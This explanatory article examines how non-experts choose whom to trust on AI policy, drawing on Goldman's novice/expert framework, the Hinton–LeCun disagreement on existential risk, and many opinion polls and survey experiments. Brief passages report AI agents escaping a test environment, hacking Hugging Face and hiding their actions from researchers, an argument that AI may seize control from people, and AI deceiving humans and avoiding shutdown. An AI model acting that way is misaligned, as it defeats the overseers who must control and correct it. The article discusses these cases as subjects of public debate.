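# How the public chooses whom to trust on AI policy

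## Why non-experts depend on others, and how their trust is studied

Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers study public trust in those who make claims about artificial intelligence (AI). This trust matters for AI policy because few voters can check the technical claims on which the case for or against regulation rests. A voter who wants to know whether an AI system could slip out of its developer's control has to rely on an intermediary, a source through which non-experts receive and judge technical claims they cannot check themselves. Scientists, AI companies, campaign groups, journalists, online creators and chatbots all act as intermediaries, and they often contradict one another.

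Within a fortnight in October 2026, an American voter could have come across two opposing expert opinions on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies today's AI, sees a 10% to 20% chance that the technology will destroy humanity within the next few decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covers an interview in which he told the *Guardian* that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton, is not worried "at all" about such an outcome, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). A voter considering a candidate's position on AI regulation has no way of testing either opinion.

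### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The best-known account of this predicament is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over a rival while remaining a novice. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman argued that it need not be. A voter may lack Hinton's reasons for his conclusion and still have reasons to think they are better than LeCun's.

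Goldman listed five places to look for such reasons: the arguments each side gives, agreement among other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Anyone who reads the news can find the arguments. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's argument that an AI pursuing a goal will work out its own subgoals, which may include taking control away from people because that is the way to get things done. This could happen without a malicious user. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports LeCun's response to such worries in Seoul in October. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will appear overnight because AI improves gradually across many fields.

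Hinton and LeCun also appeal to the same event. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton stresses that the agents worked out how to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. LeCun says they did "exactly what they've been asked to do" in an enclosure that people had designed badly. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can establish whether it is true, and esoteric if not. That the hack took place is exoteric, but the disagreement depends on an esoteric question, whether the hack is a sign of what more capable systems will do.

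Goldman thought a novice might still learn something from how two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. But this requires a sustained exchange, and our voter has two separate interviews. Goldman also warned that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since debaters and well-coached witnesses acquire them by practice.

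Hinton and LeCun have nearly equal credentials. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current boom, though Hinton's Nobel Prize might give him a slight edge. It is harder to tell what the prizes certify. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", a remark that Scribner (2026) quoted in *Enough predictions*. Huang has a commercial interest in AI, but his point holds regardless, and it applies equally to LeCun's reassurance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine learning specialists had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety research, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned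 about catastrophe. Perhaps the unconcerned lack the relevant expertise, or perhaps people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. A voter would need to know which explanation is right to judge whose credentials count, and working that out takes expertise.

Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman noted that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. When only one of two experts has a motive to distort the truth, the novice can reasonably prefer the other. LeCun was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs, which presumably stands to lose from heavy regulation. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, according to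 DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese technology column. This comparison favors Hinton, but LeCun says people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means the agenda of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. Goldman thought a bias running through a whole research community was more serious than one person's financial stake, because it is harder for outsiders to see. Such a bias could exist in a field that depends on funding for AI risk or in one that depends on funding for AI.

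Goldman had the most hope for track records. A statement that only experts can judge now (esoteric) may later become one that novices can check (exoteric). Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have some special way of knowing, and a novice can recognize this without understanding the method. Verified experts can then vouch for others or train them, so trust can spread from a few confirmed cases.

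Existential risk is a very poor subject for this test. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to use the result. If it does not, that would not disprove Hinton's estimate, because a 10% to 20% chance of disaster is also an 80% to 90% chance of none. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", and he says he gives the number to convey that the risk is serious. Voters could look at the record on smaller claims instead, but the parties disagree about that too. Huang says all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. Hinton replies that people dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened." A patient voter could check some of these claims one by one, but it would still be unclear how far being right about rogue agents makes someone right about extinction.

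### Why counting experts can mislead

The remaining test is whether experts agree. On the day Hinton's interview ran, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. The signatories want a global organization to set rules for containing AI models with hacking skills, but a person could sign such a letter while thinking extinction very unlikely. The closest thing to a head count on the risk itself is a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The median is fairly stable across wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, written by the team that ran it, three of four differently worded questions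 produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%. Both camps can cite these results, because the typical researcher puts the risk well above zero, as Hinton would want, but half put it at 5% or lower, which is below Hinton's range.

Even a lopsided count of opinions would need careful interpretation, because people may not have formed their opinions independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. The same is true of a rumor heard from four people who all got it from the same source.

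He backs this with a short piece of probability theory. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, say that AI poses a grave existential risk, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts believe it. How far the pair of opinions should move a listener depends on how much likelier the pair is if $H$ is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

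The left-hand fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, he agrees whether or not $H$ is true, so the numerator and denominator of the right-hand fraction both equal 1 and the fraction changes nothing. A second expert who copies the first only 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1.

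Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger from AI is real, and an expert is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it is not. One warning should raise the voter's estimate to about 18%. A second warning, from an equally reliable expert who reached the view independently, should raise it to about 31%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 18%, no matter how many times the warning is repeated.

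Even if two experts did not work in isolation, the second one's agreement counts if that expert had some chance of catching the first one's mistake, for instance by looking for holes in the argument before accepting it. Goldman thought novices could often assume this of scientists, who tend to be critical of one another. But when opinion is divided, as it is among AI researchers, novices can conclude little from the size of each group, because a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. To compare the groups, a voter would have to know who learned what from whom.

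Counting how many sources agree can be misleading when the sources are chatbots. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. A voter who consulted five chatbots would probably get five similar numbers near the bottom of Hinton's range, and might well treat each as separate confirmation. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Copying may not fully explain the answers, since more expensive models gave higher figures, but it means that the number of chatbots that agree is almost no evidence.

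The philosopher David Coady criticizes Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree*. He accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions which depend on one another never add weight, and says the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. An exception might arise when followers had several gurus to choose from and some skill in choosing. Their choice would give a newcomer evidence about the guru's reliability, which the calculation above takes as already known. This would help a voter who had reason to think the followers chose well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up the problem altogether.

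### Trust, trustworthiness and influence

Goldman asks what a novice would be justified in believing. How novices actually choose is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the listener's attitude toward a source, while a trustworthy source is one that knows the subject and reports on it honestly. Goldman similarly distinguishes having expertise from having a reputation for it. Surveys measure trust and reputation. A survey finding that 70% of a country trusts its scientists on AI would not show whether those scientists are right, and people may place very little trust in a source that deserves it.

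The trust people report in polls also differs from influence, which is how much a source changes their views. Someone may say they trust university scientists most, yet never listen to one and get all their opinions on AI from a podcast. Someone else may distrust technology executives and still be alarmed when one warns about his own product.

Researchers study this trust in three main ways. The simplest is a trust rating. In a hypothetical poll of 3,000 voters about a rule requiring AI companies to pass independent safety tests before releasing a powerful model, for example, 70% might say they trust scientists on AI and 30% might say they trust AI executives. Such ratings show how people describe their own attitudes, and repeated polls can track a rise or fall. The ratings don't show whether anyone would change their mind on a scientist's advice.

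The pollster could then look for a correlation. Suppose 60% of those who trust scientists support the rule, against 45% of everyone else. Scientists may have persuaded the people who trust them, but people who already wanted the rule may also have come to trust scientists for supporting it, or something else, such as education, may encourage both attitudes. Much research on AI opinion relies on correlations like this. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites earlier work in which support for developing AI was correlated with trust in the scientists involved, which might mean only that people who like a technology think well of its makers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used 2023 data on 1,099 US adults to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Its analysis held constant gender, politics,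 education, income and several other factors. This rules out some alternative explanations, but not those involving factors that nobody measured, and it cannot establish which attitude came first.

A survey experiment gets around this by randomly varying what respondents see, so that researchers can attribute differences in the answers to it. The pollster splits the 3,000 voters at random into three groups of 1,000 and shows everyone the same short argument for the rule. One group sees it with no name, another under a scientist's name, and the third under an executive's. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in education, party and everything else, measured or not, apart from small accidental differences. Suppose support is 50% with no name, 56% with the scientist's and 49% with the executive's. With groups of this size, gaps of up to about four points can easily arise by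 chance. So the scientist's name raised support and the executive's made no detectable difference, regardless of how people rate their trust in either. The group that saw no name is essential, since without it the pollster could not tell whether the scientist had raised support or the executive had lowered it.

Polling one audience before and after it hears a speaker is a weaker design because there is no similar group that missed the talk for comparison, and the audience may be unusual to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees of an event at Harvard. Before it started, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%.

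Survey experiments also have limits. Respondents read one message, with more attention than they might give it at home, and usually answer within minutes. Outside the survey, voters hear rival messages for months or hear none. The imaginary experiment does not show why the scientist's name worked. To find out, a researcher has to vary the possible reasons as well, for example by telling some respondents that the scientist owns shares in an AI company.

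There are four competing explanations of how people decide whom to trust. The first is that they look for competence and believe whoever seems to know the subject best. The second is that they consider motives and discount anyone who stands to gain from being believed. The third is that they look for shared values and trust sources that seem to want what they want. The fourth is that they already have a feeling about the technology and trust whoever confirms it.

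## Whom people say they trust on AI

Any explanation of how people choose whom to trust has to fit their stated trust, meaning what they tell pollsters. Their answers on AI can look contradictory. In one American poll, half the public trusts the technology companies developing AI, while in another, barely a quarter trusts the people who lead such companies. Much of the gap comes from differences between the questions.

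### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of where Americans turn for guidance on AI. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies and favors strong regulation of AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population.

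In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents said they heard about AI mainly from social media, traditional news media and science communicators, and that they would trust AI researchers at universities most for guidance on AI safety. International bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also ranked high. Many people who trust university researchers therefore probably hear from them only through social media or the news, if at all.

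One in five respondents trusted nobody. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%) and people who said they knew nothing about it (31%), so some of this distrust may reflect disengagement. It was also higher among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%) and the respondents who knew most about what AI can do (26%), so some people who trust nobody have evidently paid attention to AI.

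Bryson Gillette measured respondents' knowledge of AI by asking whether AI could already do each of 16 things. The 15% who got seven or fewer right trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits. They also put technology companies first when asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, while the public as a whole put them fourth, behind scientific organizations and government regulators. This group was younger than average, 78% had no college degree, and 29% had never used AI tools.

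The test is questionable evidence that people trust AI companies less as they learn more, because two of the capabilities on it were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half of respondents knew that AI can already do these things, and people who follow warnings about AI are the most likely to know. A low score may therefore partly show that someone has not heard the warnings, which would help explain why low scorers are more lenient toward the companies. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, or who used AI often, were also more open to company involvement than the public as a whole.

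### Why companies score 50% in one poll and 24% in another

A month earlier, between August 28 and September 4, 2025, Fathom polled 2,036 Americans. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check AI systems. Respondents rated how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) gives 56% for independent experts, 50% for technology companies developing AI and 42% for federal agencies. Its summary also gives 35% for the federal government, but the body attributes that number to elected officials in Washington.

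Companies do much better here than in the institute's survey. They trail the experts by only six points. Twenty percent of respondents trust companies "a lot" and 22% trust the experts "a lot", a difference within the margin of error.

The format of the questions probably explains part of this. The institute asked people whom they trusted most, so someone who trusts professors a great deal and companies a little might name only the professors. Fathom had people rate each group separately, so the same person would count as trusting both. The questions also covered different tasks, giving guidance on safety and ensuring that AI has guardrails. Companies are at a disadvantage as advisers because they have something to sell. But they build AI, so guardrails are partly their job, and a respondent could say that companies will manage this without wanting their advice.

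Respondents also answered the surveys in different frames of mind. The institute's respondents read that companies intend to build AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, and that many researchers think this could follow within months or weeks of AI matching human experts. If they answered the question about trusted guides after reading this, it may have lowered their trust in companies. Fathom's respondents seem to have already been well disposed to AI, with 36% saying they were excited about it and 33% concerned. In a Pew Research Center study that Euronews (2026) reported about a year later, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The questions were worded differently, and opinion may have soured in between, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Fathom's 50% is somewhat high.

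A sponsor can get results that suit it without doing anything improper, because it chooses which options to offer and which numbers to put in the headline. The institute emphasizes the demand for strong regulation, and Fathom emphasizes trust in independent experts, whom it would like to govern AI.

Pollsters with less of a stake in AI policy find lower trust in companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between February 17 and 23, 2026. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers a national poll of adults released on September 30. In the table, "some" trust or confidence always counts as a positive answer.

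| Survey | Whom it asked about | Trusted to do what | At least some trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | Technology companies developing AI | Ensure AI has proper guardrails | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 33% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | No task named | 24% |

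Most of the trust in the right-hand column is lukewarm. Pew's 33% consists of 25% who have "some" confidence in companies and 8% who have "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Pew's headline leaves out the "some" group and reports that 59% have little or no confidence. Pew could also have reported that a third of Americans have at least some confidence in companies.

The surveys also measure different things. Gallup's "businesses" include any shop or bank that uses AI, while Quinnipiac asked respondents to judge people. Naming specific people doesn't raise trust much. In August 2026 the pollster Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, for the broadcaster CNBC, which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35%, while 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company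 Palantir. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which ran on November 13, doesn't mention responsibility or AI safety. Someone might think an executive is honest "in general" and still doubt that he can keep a powerful system under control.

Wording can change whether the same polling firm finds net trust or net distrust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) draws on surveys by Morning Consult, which tracks brand reputations, and measures net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. In May 2026, AI companies had a net trust of −14 when 1,048 US adults were asked whether the companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly. A month earlier, ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Gemini and Apple Intelligence, averaged +8.5 when people were asked whether each would "do the right thing". People seem to think better of AI products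 they know than of the industry that makes them.

### Government or companies

In these ratings, the federal government usually does worse than the companies it would regulate. In Pew's survey, 25% of respondents had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, eight points below the figure for companies. The government's net trust rating in Morning Consult's poll was −28, the lowest of 16 groups and institutions. Some of this distrust depends on who is in office. Since 2024, Democrats have become much less confident in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans somewhat more confident, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

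Most Americans nevertheless want rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question did not specify who would write the standards, which is what people are least sure about.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organization RAND. Respondents were asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could pick one answer from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than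 half picked one of the two partnerships. The researchers interpreted "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents could also have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list, or because they wanted university scientists, who were not on it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and reach (national or international).

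A respondent might have to choose between an international rule that technology firms write to protect people and a national rule that the government writes to promote innovation. A single choice reveals little, because the respondent may care only about safety. But each author appears equally often with each purpose and with national and international scope, so those other features balance out over thousands of choices. If people choose government proposals more often than proposals by firms, the author must be the reason. Respondents never have to say whom they trust, and they cannot approve of everyone because they must pick one proposal.

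A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They chose a safety proposal 12 percentage points more often than an innovation proposal, but a government proposal only about three points more often than one by a technology firm. The three-point gap slightly understates the preference for government, because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same author, which meant the author could not affect the choice. When the authors differed, people chose the government's proposal roughly 53% of the time, which is still a mild preference. People did not reject rules by firms either, since even the less popular kinds of proposal averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

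The preference for government was also three to four points stronger on the second and third topics respondents saw than on the first. Since the average was only about three points, respondents must have started out close to indifferent. They may have paid more attention to the author once they were used to the format, or formed a view as they went.

Americans were among those who preferred government rules to company rules, although they rate the government below companies in the other polls. These findings are compatible because a person can expect officials to regulate AI badly and still think it worse for companies to write their own rules.

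### How far the American pattern travels

In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people in China, Germany and the United Kingdom also preferred government to firms. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. A possible reason is that people in these last three countries trust ChatGPT more. Laughlin reports Morning Consult's figures on net trust in ChatGPT for 28 countries, including six of those in the experiment. Net trust was 73 in India, 56 in Brazil and 50 in South Africa, but 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom.

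Six countries are too few to prove a connection. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology, which would explain the answers in Brazil and South Africa even if people there don't especially like AI companies. The Indian result also depends on how the sample was weighted. The online sample included few Indians with little education, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. Without the weights, Indians preferred government. Still, the low American ratings are clearly not a universal reaction to AI. The United States ranks 21st of the 28 countries on trust in ChatGPT, and Canada, at 3, is last.

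Views are more alike among wealthy English-speaking countries. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. In Morning Consult's ranking of 198 industries by how much Americans distrust them, tobacco is first and AI is tenth.

### What the answers agree on and leave open

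When American pollsters ask about independent experts and AI companies in the same terms, people say they trust the experts more, though how much more depends heavily on the question. In Morning Consult's poll, schools and universities, which employ the most trusted researchers, had a net trust of −3, against −14 for AI companies. Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

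Opinions about particular companies are much less settled than the ratings suggest. Laughlin reports that about three-quarters of Americans either did not know Anthropic, a leading AI developer, or had no opinion of it. Yet 98% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave an answer when asked about the leaders of AI companies. Many must have been judging a type of person, perhaps a technology billionaire they had seen in the news. Such impressions could change quickly if people learn more about a company, or last for years if they don't.

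Stated trust is also a poor predictor of what people want done about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. After controlling for factors such as age, education and how risky people thought AI was, they found that perceived risk and knowledge about AI significantly predicted the answers, but trust in technology firms and trust in government did not.

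The ratings do not show why experts do better than companies. Fathom, for example, described the group that got 56% as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest". Respondents might have chosen these experts for their knowledge, for having nothing to sell, or for seeming to be on the public's side. Respondents already uneasy about AI might have chosen them because they expected them to be uneasy too.

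## The view that people look for competence

On the competence view, people judging claims about AI defer to whoever seems to know most, much as they call a plumber about a leaking pipe. This makes sense for anyone who cannot check the claims, since a source that knows the subject is more likely to be right. It is also easy, because people can see a job title or a university's name at a glance but cannot see motives that way. The view would explain why Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked university researchers first as guides on AI safety, and why Fathom found more trust in independent experts than in elected officials.

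Experiments on trust in scientists support this view. In *'Follow the science'*, a study from the coronavirus pandemic, British and American respondents judged invented scientists who varied on eight attributes. Describing a scientist's work as high rather than low in quality raised trust by 27 percentage points, more than any other attribute. Describing the scientist as in touch with everyday life raised it by 14 points. In *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023), 1,005 Americans chose between invented candidates for a local scientific advisory board. They preferred physicists, medical scientists and environmental scientists to economists by 16 to 31 points, and university scientists to government ones by nine points. When respondents also saw the candidates' political parties, they gave less weight to field and workplace, but party counted for less when they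 rated how well qualified a candidate was.

These experiments make competence easier to see than it usually is. Respondents in the pandemic study read that a scientist's work was good, but a voter comparing Hinton with LeCun cannot tell how good their work is. People evidently value competence when someone points it out, but it is less clear how much it affects whom they trust when the experts on both sides have Turing Awards.

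### The same article under different names

The classic experiment on the subject avoids this problem by changing only the name on an article. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course short articles on four controversies, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students read an article on this attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Each article came in a version for and a version against, so that either source could plausibly have written it. In an apparently unrelated survey five days earlier, 94% of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

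Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved toward an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away. The net figure was 23% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the article on submarines, it was 36% when the article was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. The source affected whether students accepted the conclusion but had little effect on how well they learned the facts. They got about 3.3 of four quiz questions right with both kinds of source.

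Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this delayed rise, known as the sleeper effect, and the main analysis here rests on only 61 students. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a famous name's immediate influence will last.

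The experiment is weaker evidence for the competence view than it looks, because the students rated the sources on trustworthiness, not knowledge. An American student in 1951 could have thought *Pravda* well informed about submarines and still distrusted it. The experiment also had no version without a named source, as Hovland and Weiss pointed out, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name raised agreement or *Pravda*'s lowered it. The result that best fits the competence view concerns the future of movie theaters. A Hollywood gossip columnist, who wrote about movies for a living but whom only 21% trusted, produced a slightly larger net change in opinion than *Fortune* magazine, 17% against 13%. Only about 30 students read each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

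### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

Later researchers divided a source's standing into parts. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced the Muenster inventory, a questionnaire developed in Germany that measures three of them. Expertise is knowledge of the subject, integrity is honesty and respect for scientific standards, and benevolence is good intentions toward other people and society. Respondents rate an expert on 14 seven-point scales, each running between a pair of opposites such as competent and incompetent, honest and dishonest, or considerate and inconsiderate.

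To test whether people distinguish these qualities, Hendriks and colleagues had 137 people, mostly young and well educated, rate six invented writers of a blog post about neurology. A professor with an international reputation scored 6.4 for expertise, and a second-year medical student scored 3.8. Their integrity scores were much closer, at 5.0 and 4.6, so people evidently did not think the professor was much more honest because he knew more.

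Dishonesty, however, did affect how much people thought an author knew. A neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 4.8 for expertise, while one who belonged to an initiative for publishing all data scored 5.9. The description of the first man included nothing about his grasp of neurology. Marking him down still makes some sense, since a researcher who hides awkward results may well be wrong about his subject. But a low score for competence in a survey can therefore be partly a judgment about honesty.

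### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best test of the competence view on AI comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They used a scale of 13 statements, each of which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover five topics:

- credibility, meaning whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values
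- prudence, which includes whether they cut corners or create unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction, such as catching mistakes and preventing fraud
- benefit to the country and to people like the respondent

The answers come from a panel of US adults whom the survey firm SSRS recruited by random sampling, while many online panels are made up of volunteers. The surveys had 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Both covered AI scientists and scientists in general. The table gives average 2025 scores for some of the statements. Higher scores are more favorable, even on negative statements.

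| Statement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

Americans on average think AI scientists are competent, and only slightly less so than other scientists. The gap in trustworthiness is more than twice as large, so even if people thought AI scientists were as competent as other scientists, most of their disadvantage would remain. Some of the competence gap may also reflect distrust, because the German respondents rated a dishonest neurologist as less competent. People don't seem to think AI scientists are unusually sloppy or fraudulent, since the gaps for cutting corners and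 preventing fraud are tiny.

In 2024, 49% of Americans agreed that AI scientists were competent and 28% that they were trustworthy, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024), which ran the surveys. For scientists in general, the figures were 70% and 59%. Only 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like them.

A defender of the competence view could reply that AI scientists do worst on unintended consequences, and that foreseeing consequences is a kind of competence. An engineer may be very good at building a system and have little idea what it will do to schools or elections. The public could then be looking for competence and finding that AI scientists lack the kind that matters for policy. This reply is reasonable, and *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) fits it, reporting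 that about 70% of Americans expect AI to have harmful unintended consequences. But poor foresight does not explain why so few people think AI scientists share their values.

Another possibility is that "AI scientists" makes people think of employees of AI companies. Sonmez and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe that industry scientists cared about the public's interests. This is a problem for the competence view, because company researchers work with models that nobody else has seen and should know the latest systems at least as well as anyone. Yet Bryson Gillette's respondents preferred university researchers. Respondents may not know how much expertise has moved into companies, or they may know and care more about something else.

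It is also uncertain how much a scientist's standing affects views on policy. When Walter and colleagues asked about federal research funding in 2025, belief that AI science was beneficial predicted support for funding it about twice as strongly as the perceived credibility of AI scientists did. The scale's five topics and political ideology together explained 20% of the variation in support for funding AI research, compared with 46% for science in general. So people's views on AI funding depend largely on things the scale does not measure.

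### Whether a scientist's name changes minds about AI

If people defer to competence, a claim about AI should influence them more when it comes from a scientist than from a journalist. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this in a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in the IZA paper *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Beforehand, respondents rated their trust in information from scientists at about 74 out of 100 and from news media at about 47.

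Brodeur and colleagues then divided them at random into five groups of about 430. One group read nothing. Two read good news, that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other measures. The other two read bad news, that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. In each pair, one group read that the information came from scientific research and the other that it came from a news article. The texts were otherwise almost identical.

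Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. Good news raised the rating by 20 points when it came from a scientist and by 21 when it came from the news. Bad news lowered it by 28 points from a scientist and by 30 from the news. A 27-point gap in stated trust therefore made practically no difference to what people believed. Bad news also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points. The rise was larger when the bad news came from a scientist, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The source reliably affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled refrigerator, and one such result is unsurprising with so many comparisons.

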